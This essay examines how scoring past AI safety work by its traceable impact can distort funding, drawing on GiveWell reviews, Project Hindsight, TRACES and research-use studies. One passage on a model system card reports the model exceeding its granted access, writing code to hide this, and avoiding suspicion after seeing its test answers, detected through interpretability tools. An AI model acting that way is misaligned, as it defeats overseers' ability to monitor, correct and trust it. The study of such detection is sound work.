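# Legibility bias: how scoring past AI safety work by its traceable impact distorts present priorities

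## What a retrospective score measures and where legibility enters

Legibility bias is the error of rating work higher because its effects are easier to trace, not because they are larger. Anyone who evaluates past work can make this error, but it has particular consequences in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, because much of the field depends on philanthropic donors. Donors often look at what earlier work achieved before they decide what to support next. Some of that work has effects that are easy to trace, as when a law contains a clause that a policy group drafted or an AI company trains its models with a published method. Other work changed people's beliefs, their career choices or the conduct they expect of AI companies, and these changes can seldom be traced to one cause.

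A retrospective score is a judgement of how much a past piece of work achieved. It can be a number, such as an estimate of deaths averted, or a label, such as "not successful" for a grant.

### Who produces the scores

The best-documented practice comes from global health. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes how the nonprofit, which researches charities and directs donations to them, reviews its grants two to three years after making them. Its staff talk to grantees and others involved, examine programme data, and compare a new estimate of cost-effectiveness with the one that justified the grant. The first two reviews covered grants in Nigeria. For a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays caregivers small sums to bring children in for vaccination, GiveWell had projected 4,300 averted deaths and now estimates 7,900, because enrolling a child cost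 about $20 rather than the expected $40. For the first $5.5 million of a grant to Helen Keller Intl, which supports vitamin A supplements for young children, the estimate fell from 2,200 averted deaths to 450.

Estimates like these influence later funding. GiveWell reasons that it may have been underfunding a programme that beats expectations. Low estimates can also end work early. Helen Keller Intl left two Nigerian states soon after starting there because estimates from 2022 put those states below GiveWell's funding threshold. GiveWell now thinks the quick exits may have strained relations with the state governments, and it has become more cautious about state-level data, which it considers especially noisy.

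In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a staff member said that systematic reviews of this kind are "extremely rare" among grantmakers, "as far as I know". Most funders presumably judge past work less formally, from grant reports, conversation and reputation. At least one funder in AI safety has made a more deliberate attempt. Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has a team for capacity building, meaning work that brings people into the field and trains them. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the team ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 asking people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Respondents numbered in the low hundreds. The team wanted to evaluate its own past grants and inform the funder's view of capacity building as a whole.

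Outside evaluators produce scores too, usually with less information. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, graded 23 grants from a fund that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including risks from AI. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and limited his effort, aiming to get most of the value in a fraction of the time.

Organisations also judge themselves, most often when they are raising money. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, supports its appeal to donors with the record of earlier thinkers in its area, whose good ideas "did seem to win out, and surprisingly quickly". It adds that people in government, AI companies and regulators now take an interest in such ideas. An organisation raising money knows far more about its own work than Sempere could learn from a search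 engine, but also has far more to gain from a high score.

### What the scores are supposed to estimate

The quantity that a donor should care about is counterfactual impact: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If Y₁ is the outcome with the work and Y₀ the outcome without it, then

counterfactual impact = Y₁ − Y₀.

An evaluator can observe at least part of Y₁ but none of Y₀, which has to come from a comparison group, a model or a guess. The vitamin A grant shows how much a score can depend on Y₀. Part of the fall from 2,200 deaths to 450 came from new data showing that more Nigerian children receive the supplements without any campaign than GiveWell had assumed. (The rest came from lower estimates of vitamin A deficiency.) Helen Keller Intl's score would have dropped even if it had reached exactly as many children as planned. AI safety has no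 household surveys from which to estimate Y₀, so if a policy group's clause ends up in a law, the evaluator has to judge whether legislators would have written something similar anyway.

Attribution is the separate task of dividing credit for an outcome among its contributors. Suppose two groups campaign for a bill that passes but would have failed if either group had stayed out. Each group's counterfactual impact is the whole bill, so the two impacts add up to two bills, although only one passed. An attribution rule divides the credit so that the shares add up to one bill. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors might have joined, and here it gives each group half. A donor who adds up counterfactual impacts as if they were shares of credit will count some achievements more than once.

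Evaluators can rarely measure impact directly, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. One grant that Sempere graded gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Miles's videos had drawn about 20,000 views each at the time of the grant; the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at roughly 7 cents a view, and considered even 30 cents cheap after allowing for the share of the credit due to Miles's other income. He graded the grant "more successful than expected". He also wrote that the deciding factor was probably whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which remained uncertain and hard to measure.

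### Traceable and diffuse effects

Legibility is how easily an outside evaluator can observe an effect and connect it to the work that caused it. An effect can be illegible because it is hard to observe or because it is hard to trace to its cause. A video's view count is legible because the number is public and belongs to that video. When a viewer joins an AI safety team four years later, her job is easy to observe, but nothing about it shows that the video influenced her, and she may not remember the video herself.

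A traceable effect is one with high legibility. When a policy group publishes wording for a rule on reporting AI accidents and a legislature enacts that wording, anyone can lay the two documents side by side. A diffuse effect spreads over many people and years, with no single trail back to its cause. If thousands of students gradually come to think of AI alignment as a serious subject, after some mixture of videos, books, courses and arguments with friends, each source contributed something and no document records how much. The difference is one of degree, and a single piece of work often has effects of both sorts, as Miles's videos probably do. (The writer Wei Dai uses "legible" in another sense, for safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can readily understand; here the word describes the effects of work, whatever problem the work addresses.)

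Work can be highly legible and still have little impact. A clause that matches a group's proposal word for word has almost no counterfactual impact if the legislature already had a near-identical clause in its own draft. The formula Y₁ − Y₀ also has no term for how visible the difference is. Legibility enters later, when an evaluator with limited time estimates that difference from whatever evidence they can find.

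Sempere reports how legibility entered his own evaluation of 23 grants. Of these, 11 had done as well as expected or better and 6 had fallen short. He found very little information about the remaining 6, which had received $287,900, or 36% of the money. At first he leaned towards counting this lack of information against them. Then he followed up on some of the grants and found that certain grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or difficult for an outsider to understand. These were concrete outputs of small projects, and a change in what a research community takes seriously would be even harder to find with a search engine.

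### Three claims that need separate evidence

An argument about legibility bias usually contains three claims: that diffuse effects are harder to see, that scores therefore understate them, and that funding then moves away from them. Evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for all three.

Showing that diffuse effects are harder to see requires cases where someone knows from another source what a project did and can check whether the evaluator's method detected it. Sempere's follow-up is a small case of this kind. It supports the claim for quick searches by an outsider, but provides little evidence about a funder who talks to its grantees every month.

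An evaluator who cannot see an effect will not necessarily understate it. The evaluator might record a zero, but might also leave a blank, as Sempere did when he kept a separate category for grants with little information. Others might make a generous guess or take the organisation's word for it. Outsiders cannot easily check a claim to have influenced the thinking of people in government, so it may earn too much credit as easily as too little. Finding the direction of the error therefore requires an independent estimate of how large the diffuse effects were. Even where measurement is comparatively good, errors can be large. Within two weeks of publishing its first reviews, GiveWell found a mistake in its calculations and raised its estimate of the deaths averted by all its funding to New Incentives (about $120 million) from roughly 27,000 to roughly 45,000.

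A funder can hold a biased score without moving money because of it. It might set aside a fixed budget for training and field-building regardless of scores, or trust its staff's judgement over any formal review. Diffuse work can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to scoring. Forethought points out that several organisations that developed early ideas about advanced AI no longer exist, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Their closure reduced capacity for work with mostly diffuse effects, but it isn't evidence that low scores were the cause. Showing that would require grant records in which funding shifted because of a score.

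### Why an accurate score can go wrong later

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for raising it. The reward gives them a reason to raise the measure in the easiest way available, even if that does nothing for the goal.

The law has formal versions, but a simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose an evaluator counts, for each policy group, the clauses in recent laws that match the group's earlier proposals. When the groups made those proposals, they didn't know anyone would count matches. The groups with many matches were mostly those that legislators listened to, so the count tracked influence well. A funder sees this and starts to pay by the count. Groups now have a reason to drop difficult proposals, favour clauses that were likely to pass anyway, and publish the wording early enough to claim it. The count rises while counterfactual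 impact stays flat or falls. The original check on the count was sound, but it covered groups that had no stake in the result. Scores that were fair to diffuse work at first could therefore become unfair to it later, even if the evaluator calculates them the same way.

### Why the question presses in 2026

Large sums may soon reach donors who have never made a grant. The Associated Press article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic reached a record valuation of $1.5 trillion on its stock market debut. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add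 at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. A post in the Center for Global Development's series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* gives Ransohoff's range as $37 billion to $100 billion. The *Asterisk* magazine article *What should we do about all this AI money?* compares the new capital to 100 GiveWells and predicts that it will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

These are intentions, and they depend on share prices that could fall. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a good part of the money will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But AI safety is a small enough field that a modest fraction of the money would change it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building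 in 2024. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that it expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor in 2026. Five per cent of Ransohoff's lower figure would be $1.85 billion a year.

The new donors mainly lack experience of giving. Many know AI far better than a typical philanthropist does, and some already move in AI safety circles. But Kat Rosqueta, who directs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that people who have worked hard in one corner of technology face an "ignorance gap" about the problems they might fund. An engineer can read an alignment paper and form a view of it, but judging what a fellowship programme did for its alumni, or what five years of conversations with civil servants achieved, requires getting to know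 the people involved, which takes time. The head of one company that manages charitable accounts told Pollard that he expects this generation to give sooner than earlier ones did. Donors in a hurry will probably rely on published track records, or on advisers who also have track records in mind.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued for new philanthropic funders, and Transformer quotes its appeal to them to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". New donors can do that if they judge past work for themselves. If they all rely on the same short list of visible successes, any legibility bias in that list will affect all their portfolios.

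## How evaluators trace an outcome to its causes, and where the trail ends

An evaluator can connect a piece of work to its results in two ways. In backward tracing, the evaluator starts from an outcome, such as a law or a working machine, and looks for the events that made it possible. In forward tracing, the evaluator starts from the work, such as a grant or a paper, and looks for later uses of it. Both methods require choosing which cases to examine, how many years to cover (the observation window), what counts as an event and when to stop searching. These choices can greatly change the answer, even when everyone involved is careful and honest.

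In the 1960s, two US government agencies paid for studies that traced technologies back to the research behind them. Project Hindsight, the Defense Department's study, attributed about 0.3% of the events it identified to undirected science, which roughly means research that nobody had organised around a practical problem. TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, placed about 70% of its events in a similar category.

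### Working backward from a weapon

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) covers 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment, including a howitzer, a cargo aircraft, two versions of the Minuteman missile and a navigation satellite. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, started from finished weapons because people who do basic research seldom know where their results end up, and asking them would have missed many applications.

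Where they could, Isenson's teams compared each system with an older one that did the same job and looked for the new knowledge that explained the improvement. This method strongly affected the result because it left out whatever the two systems shared. Minuteman I and Minuteman II, for example, depended on the same basic physics, so that physics could not explain why the second was better. Studying only the differences might be reasonable for a manager planning the next upgrade, but it reveals little about the value of physics. Isenson knew that the choice of systems would influence the findings, and remarked that a study of the first atomic bomb would probably have looked different, with a few very important events involving Einstein, Fermi and a handful of other physicists.

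The unit the teams counted was the "research or exploratory development event", a fairly brief period in which someone conceived an idea and first showed that it could work. Isenson wanted events to be brief because he planned to study how each one had been managed, and a short event would have one manager, one funding policy and a few identifiable people. The definition therefore favoured contributions with a clear author.

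Education could not count as an event, however much it mattered. Of the contributors whose details the project had, more than nine in ten held degrees in science or engineering, and Isenson called their schooling an important payoff of university research. He also noted that engineers constantly used old science they had learned as students, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but this added no events to the count either.

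Every event counted equally, so the transistor counted the same as an advance in welding aluminium that made the howitzer lighter. Isenson argued that each part was necessary, since a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. This is true, but counterfactual impact depends on how easily someone else would have supplied each part, and necessary parts can differ greatly in this respect.

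A team first studied a system's documents and talked to the engineers who had developed it. For each apparently new component, they asked whoever had used it where the idea had come from. The source might be a document or a person. They followed each answer up with another interview and the same question until they reached the originator. Hundreds of people searched their files and memories to help answer these questions.

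Isenson estimated that the teams had found over 95% of the relevant events for two naval mines but only 20% for the C-141 cargo aircraft. They found a larger share when the people involved were easier to reach or the equipment was simpler. Overall, he thought the 710 events they documented were between a third and a half of what an exhaustive search might have found. He assumed that the missing events were of much the same kinds, but that may be wrong, since the teams generally preferred to pursue a sequence of related events in one field over scattered leads across many.

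Each team had about three months and stopped when it and Isenson felt sure they had a representative sample. If the older system had contained a cruder form of a technology, the team traced that technology back only to the older system's development. Otherwise it went back to about 1945, or to 1935 for new science.

Even without a cut-off, long trails are hard to follow. Suppose each link between one contributor and the next has an 80% chance of surviving in someone's files or memory, independently of the others. An evaluator will reconstruct a two-link trail 64% of the time (0.8²) but a six-link trail only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Evaluators will therefore more often miss work that is many steps from the outcome, even if every step was essential. The number of possible sources also grows with each step back, so searching further back takes more work as well as being less reliable.

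### What Hindsight found

Technology accounted for 91% of the 710 events and science for 9%. In 98% of the science events, the scientist appeared to have been working on a problem that someone had already recognised. That leaves a small fraction of one per cent of all events for undirected science, usually given as 0.3%, or about two events.

*Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 article in *Science*, reported as its main finding that better weapons resulted from many innovations working together, only 10% of which existed when the older system was designed. But the share of innovations credited to undirected science became the controversial result, because the government funded basic research partly because it believed such research leads to useful technology.

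Two other findings suggest that the share was low partly because of the cut-off. Knowledge from directed basic research reached a weapon about nine years after it was conceived, while some undirected research took 20 years or more, so the cut-off would have excluded more of the slower, undirected research. The teams also traced fewer than 16% of the technology events to science done after 1935. The rest came from trial and error, were inventions that needed no scientific explanation, or drew on nineteenth-century theory such as Maxwell's equations, which was science but too old to count.

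For the systems whose events Isenson plotted over time, Hindsight's data show fewer events towards the early end of its window. If the window had cut off a large body of relevant work, one might expect events to become more common towards that end instead. This is some evidence that the window was long enough to cover the engineering that goes into an upgrade. It is weaker evidence about science, which could have peaked earlier. Old events are also harder to find, so the numbers would tend to fall towards the early end even if the true rate had been constant.

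### Who wanted which answer

Defense Department officials, who had a budget to defend, estimated that the department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, while industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion. If useful knowledge had been proportional to spending, about 40% of the knowledge in the weapons would have come from those other sources. The teams traced about 95% of it to work that the department had supported directly or indirectly, and officials concluded that they would keep asking for money to run broad research programmes. But the teams had started from weapons, which made them likely to find a lot of weapons research. If they had started from television sets, the department's share would presumably have been much smaller.

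Agencies that supported basic research had the opposite interest. In 1966, while a draft was circulating in the government, the NSF and the Office of Science and Technology expressed concern about its treatment of basic research. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* that the draft had called the contribution of recent undirected research to the systems studied "very small". The released version instead said that recent science had contributed most when the effort was oriented. Both sentences can be true of the same data, but the new one left out how small a contribution the teams had found from undirected research.

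In the preface to Hindsight's 1969 final report, department officials conceded that the project had not studied the influence of science on technology "in any comprehensive way". Isenson added that nobody could validly use the findings to judge the value of the total stock of knowledge. He doubted that anyone "unversed in wave mechanics" could have invented the transistor just by looking for a smaller and tougher amplifier.

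He did, however, consider what the counts might mean for budgets. Science events made up 9% of the total and had a median cost of about $60,000, compared with about $45,000 for technology events. He wrote that if the only aim was knowledge for use in weapons, one possible conclusion was that the budget for mathematics and physical science should be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology. He warned against applying the ratio directly to the department's existing budget, but the example shows how easily a count of traced events can become a proposal for dividing money.

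### TRACES and the longer window

In response, the National Science Foundation (NSF) commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It follows five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute did the study, working closely with NSF staff.

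They set no 20-year limit, and some of their trails reach back to the 1850s. The trail for ferrites, magnetic ceramics that early computers used for memory, starts with research on crystal chemistry in 1895. It continues through work in telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, sometimes with gaps of many years. Research on different kinds of ferrite surged in the 1930s. The trail ends in the early 1950s, when ferrites found their first commercial use in computers.

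The researchers sorted events into non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its application; mission-oriented research, aimed at a specific application; and development. About 70% of the events were non-mission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The researchers concluded that non-mission research had provided the origins of all five innovations.

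| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department, which develops and buys weapons | NSF, which funds basic research |
| Cases | 20 military systems, many of them improvements on an older system | Five civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | About 1945 for technology, 1935 for science | 1850s |
| Latest events | Included work done during the system's development | Stopped at the innovation |
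| Share for undirected or non-mission research | About 0.3% | About 70% |

The last two rows are connected. In Hindsight, 41% of the events for the Lance missile and 60% of those for Minuteman II happened after development had begun. TRACES stopped at the first successful version of each innovation, so it left out later engineering improvements. Each study thus excluded much of the work that the other study's sponsor cared about.

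### How much of the gap the window explains

The length of the window seems to explain only part of the disagreement, though critics of Hindsight complained that its window was too short. The TRACES results give a rough sense of how much the window matters. About 70% of the non-mission events had already happened twenty years before the innovation, compared with only 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

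Take 100 TRACES events, 70 of them non-mission, and discard everything more than 20 years older than the innovation. Only 21 non-mission events remain. The other 30 events were mission-oriented research, of which 62% survives, and development, which tends to come late and so should survive at a higher rate. Somewhere between 19 and 30 of them therefore remain. The non-mission share is now

21 ÷ (21 + 30) = 41% at the lowest, and 21 ÷ (21 + 19) = 53% at the highest.

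A shorter window alone would thus have reduced the non-mission share from 70% to around half. But even 41% is more than a hundred times Hindsight's 0.3%, and Hindsight's teams accepted science from as early as 1935, which gave most of their systems a window of more than 20 years.

The rest of the gap must come mainly from the cases and the definitions. A new kind of device is more likely to depend on recent science than the second version of a missile is. The two studies also defined curiosity-driven research differently. Hindsight classed research tasks as undirected if they were not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. The work of a physicist who followed her own curiosity inside a Navy programme could therefore count as directed in Hindsight and as non-mission in TRACES. The TRACES teams also had considerable freedom in classifying events,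 since each innovation had a separate team.

The comparison can't show how much each of these differences mattered, because they all varied at once. Separating them would require applying both windows and both sets of definitions to the same cases. Sherwin and Isenson had considered a longer comparison, such as one between a military radio from 1966 and one from 1916. They thought it possible but much harder, because almost every part of the radio had changed.

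Neither study measured counterfactual impact. Both started from technologies that worked, so they could not show how much research, directed or undirected, had produced no working technology. So neither Hindsight's 0.3% nor the 70% from TRACES is an estimate of the return on undirected science.

For AI safety, the comparison mainly shows that a score can depend heavily on decisions its readers may never see. Hindsight had teams of experienced engineers who spent months on each system and could interview almost anyone. An evaluator who spends an afternoon with a search engine makes the same kinds of decisions, often without writing them down.

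### Working forward from a grant or a paper

Forward tracing starts with everything a funder paid for, which avoids the problem of looking only at successes. The evaluator can then calculate what share of the work was used, although she still has to decide what counts as use.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, traced 27 years of US National Institutes of Health grants to patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent. The share rose to about 30% when the researchers also counted grants whose published papers were later cited in a patent. The grants and patents were the same in both calculations, so the difference came entirely from following the trail one step further. The researchers also found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and its chance of being cited by a patent, so in this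 setting at least, basic research did not look less useful when indirect uses were counted.

Whitehair and Johnson (2026) applied a similar method to defence research. In *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, they looked for patents that cited papers published between 2010 and 2015 with funding from four US defence agencies, then identified the companies that owned the patents. All the data are public, so the method costs very little compared with Hindsight's interviews.

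Papers funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had 6,847 patent citations, compared with 4,731 for the Office of Naval Research, 4,463 for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and 3,376 for the Army Research Office. DARPA also had the most citations per paper. About a quarter of each agency's citations came from companies with defence contracts.

Whitehair and Johnson suggest that DARPA's lead in citations per paper may reflect the type of research it funds rather than its skill in choosing the best research. The Air Force and Army offices in the sample fund only basic research, while DARPA's work is mostly applied research and advanced development, which is closer to industrial use from the start. Citations per paper may therefore partly measure how far the research is from a product. Whitehair and Johnson describe their figures as evidence that knowledge has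 spread, not as estimates of causal impact.

The records also have gaps. Security rules restrict what some defence researchers can publish, and work without a public paper never enters the data. The dataset covers citations in the full text of patents as well as the references on the front page. Earlier work on that dataset found that citations in the text tend to be to older papers and to a wider range of fields, so a search of front pages alone would have missed a disproportionate number of distant contributions. Even the fuller search finds only papers that a patent cites directly, so it misses those that influenced an inventor only through a textbook, a colleague or another paper.

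Time matters in this direction too. Papers from 2010 to 2015 had about 10 to 15 years to attract patents before the study came out. That is long for an evaluation, but most of the non-mission events in TRACES took longer to lead to an innovation.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined how the window affects the measured impact of scientific papers in *Bias against Novelty in Science*. They rated research articles published in 2001 as novel if their references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but their outcomes also varied more, so more of them did badly. Their advantage did not show in the first few years, and much of their later recognition came from outside their own field.

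An evaluator who counted citations after three years would therefore have undervalued many of the papers that turned out to matter most. Waiting longer would help, but a funder who has to decide on a grant renewal next spring can't wait 15 years. Novelty is only one kind of diffuse contribution. The study supports the conclusion that short windows disadvantage unusual research, but it does not show that slow work is better in general.

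### A case from AI safety

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7, is a good starting point for a trace. It describes the abilities and safety testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. Part of the testing used interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity rather than from what it writes.

Three interpretability methods appear in the card. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally matching a recognisable concept. An emotion vector is a pattern of activity associated with a particular emotion. In one Anthropic experiment, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as a user reported taking larger and more dangerous doses. An activation verbalizer turns internal activity into a description in plain English. According to Anthropic, a second component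 tries to reconstruct the original activity from the description alone, and the two train together until the reconstruction is good.

The verbalizers seem to have been useful. The forum post *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* describes an episode in which the model had given itself more access than it was allowed. While the model wrote code to hide this, the verbalizer's description of its activity included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". In another episode, the model had come across the answers to its own test, and the descriptions referred to avoiding suspicion. The model's written reasoning mentioned none of this. The post notes that verbalizers can produce false descriptions, so the testers had clues rather than proof.

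An evaluator who wants to know who deserves credit for this can look up the methods in the card. Two of them trace directly to Anthropic's own research. The third, the verbalizers, traces to work outside the company, according to the forum post, which cites a paper on "activation oracles" from December 17, 2025, less than four months before the card. The researchers did that work with Owain Evans as their mentor at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newer researchers with experienced ones.

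That link comes from an outside observer. Hindsight's teams would have asked the engineers at Anthropic where they got the idea, and the engineers might have given a different answer, or several. Publication dates are less reliable than such interviews. The post dates the emotion paper to April 9, two days after the card that used the method. Even if that date is right, Anthropic's testers must have had the method before the public did.

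Evaluators can use a list of methods to credit inventions. The card also names outside groups that supplied their own findings. Its list of corrections, for example, mentions Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have morally relevant interests. But people also contributed by designing the fellowship, paying for it, and persuading its participants that the problem deserved a year or more of their lives, none of which is a method or a finding. The post's author thinks the fellowships mattered a good deal because they directed talent towards these problems and many participants went on to work with AI companies or join them. An evaluator won't find this influence in a description of how a verbalizer works, but could learn about some of it by asking participants what influenced them.

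The sparse autoencoder shows how a longer window brings in earlier work. With a two-year window, the trail ends at Anthropic, whose researchers applied the method to one of the company's large models in 2024. A three-year window also includes *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023), which came from outside the large AI companies and appeared within weeks of a similar paper from Anthropic. A thirty-year window reaches back to neuroscience and *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, in which Olshausen and Field (1996) tried to explain how the brain's visual system represents what the eye sees. Their idea that a few active elements out of many can represent each image underlies the later work on language models, but nobody scoring AI safety work in 2001 would have given the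 paper any points.

Adding these contributors gives a better history, but we still don't know how much difference each one made. Two groups reached similar results in the autumn of 2023, so the field would probably have had sparse autoencoders at about the same time even if one of them hadn't done the work. The neuroscientists' counterfactual impact on AI safety is much harder to judge. Without their paper, the idea might have been discovered years later, or machine learning researchers might have found it on their own when they needed it.

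The starting point matters as much as the window. An evaluator who starts with the methods used in a safety test will mostly find people who build methods. If she started instead with the company's decision to look for concealed behaviour before release and publish what it found, she would trace it to arguments about deceptive AI, employees who took those arguments seriously and outsiders who came to expect such disclosures. This trail would be far harder to document, and she would have to decide separately whether to score the undocumented parts as zero.

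The post's author finds the case encouraging because outside research reached a frontier model so quickly. But people notice and write about the fast cases. To find out whether four months is typical, an evaluator would have to trace forward from every paper from the same programme, including those no company used.

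## What traces changes in ideas, talent and norms leave

Citations and patents link one document to another, but most diffuse effects pass through people. An official may draft a policy influenced in part by an argument read years earlier, or a student may finish a fellowship and take a job she might have found anyway. Evaluators mostly study such effects by asking people what influenced them, looking up where they now work, or comparing what organisations publish about their own conduct. This evidence is weaker than a clause in a law that matches an earlier proposal, but it does not always understate the impact of diffuse work.

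### Ideas

Research sometimes settles a decision directly, as when a trial shows that one treatment works better than another and a clinic switches. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls this instrumental use. In conceptual use, research changes how people think about a problem, and in tactical use, people cite it for strategic reasons, such as defending a position. The sociologist Carol Weiss argued that conceptual use was by far the most common in government. She called it "enlightenment" and attributed it to "knowledge creep", a slow process in which findings and concepts circulate through reading, meetings and conversation until officials treat them as things they simply know.

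Weiss's best-known evidence comes from interviews with 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) describes how she and her colleagues asked the officials whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions, and how. Only 7% described a specific use. The clearest example came from a federal official whose institute had put more emphasis on outpatient care after its data showed that most alcoholics did not need a hospital bed. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field, and 10% said they used research but could not say how. Another 22% said they did not use it consciously but thought it had entered their thinking, and 11% said they never used it.

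An evaluator who counted only specific uses would conclude that research had influenced 7% of these officials, while one who counted everyone who reported any influence would conclude 89%. Weiss concluded that the officials weren't just being polite, because they described their uses in convincing detail. But even an honest official may be wrong about what changed her mind, so the interviews can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

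Much of the vagueness arose because officials mixed research in memory with newspapers, television, colleagues' opinions and their own experience. One told the interviewers, "It is very difficult for me to sort out where I got this information." Many also denied that they made decisions at all. Federal officials said that Congress and the local agencies made the real decisions, state officials said they mostly moved money along, and local directors felt bound by everyone else's rules. In Weiss's account of how a policy can form under these conditions, a local programme calls a federal agency to ask what to do about having too many applicants, and a staff member improvises an answer. Three more cities call, staff repeat the advice, and it becomes policy. An evaluator who traced that policy back to its origin would find a phone call and no meeting where anyone had weighed the research.

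When the interviewers asked the officials to name a study that had been useful, 72% named one. Most had great difficulty, and some picked a title arbitrarily from memory or the bookshelf. People asked directly for a source therefore tend to name one, whether or not it mattered much. Sources that are famous or close to hand are the easiest to name, so influence interviews probably give them too much credit.

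Citations in government documents are also hard to interpret, because the cited research may have influenced the official's position greatly or not at all. About 15% of the officials said they looked for research to document their arguments, often before a budget hearing. One said he cared about references only when preparing for Congress. In such cases the official may have chosen the position first and found the study afterwards. Weiss also met people who used research to form a position and then cited it to defend that position.

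Conceptual influence can also take longer to appear than an evaluation lasts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, notes from a lecture by Weiss, describes her research on DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Randomised evaluations found that it didn't reduce later drug use. School districts kept it anyway, partly because they liked children getting to know a police officer. But by the time Weiss's team interviewed districts, about eight years after the first evaluation, many had cut back or ended the programme. An evaluator who checked after three years would probably have concluded that districts had ignored the research. After eight years, an evaluator might have given the research too much credit, because teenage drug use had also stopped being a national crisis by then.

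Research sometimes influences policy directly. Weiss told the journalist Stephen Dale in *In Conversation* (Dale 2003) that Ukraine had passed at least three major environmental laws based on research supported by a Canadian development agency. She considered such cases uncommon. Her own three-volume evaluation of an American anti-poverty programme in the 1960s had received no response from the government.

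Influence on ideas can be harmful, and a method that only detects influence will count the harm as success. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of Weiss's 1979 article, includes her warning that enlightenment spreads mistaken generalisations along with sound ones and favours sensational findings over important ones. According to the lecture notes, enlightenment was much less common in legislatures than in the bureaucracy, because legislators read little and rely on conversation. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* describes later interviews with 123 American state legislators and concludes that researchers who rely only on existing theories, including Weiss's, may miss contributions that legislators consider important.

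Forethought claims this kind of influence when it says that good early ideas about advanced AI won out. The current interest among officials is consistent with that claim, but testing it would require asking them how their views had changed, preferably before mentioning any of the thinkers who might deserve credit.

### Talent

Careers are easier to observe than beliefs, and most people can give some account of how they got into their line of work. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) collected such accounts from people in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes much of AI safety. Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they thought especially valuable. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) responded. Each received $200 for completing a questionnaire that took about three hours.

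Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran the survey, divided credit in several ways. They first asked respondents an open question about which four factors had most increased their expected positive impact on the world. Each answer counted as one listing, which Open Philanthropy split if the answer involved more than one source. For example, if a respondent named career coaching from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the organisation and the coach each got half a listing. Later in the questionnaire, respondents rated how much each of 34 listed organisations, written works and discussion groups had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with negative points for hindrance.

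The scores depend on how many points each level of help is worth. A book that slightly helped 30 people scores 30, the same as a mentor who helped three people a lot, at 10 points each. If "helped a lot" had been worth 5 points, the mentor would have scored half as much as the book. Open Philanthropy also produced versions of its results in which a respondent counted for more if advisers thought her career had more altruistic value.

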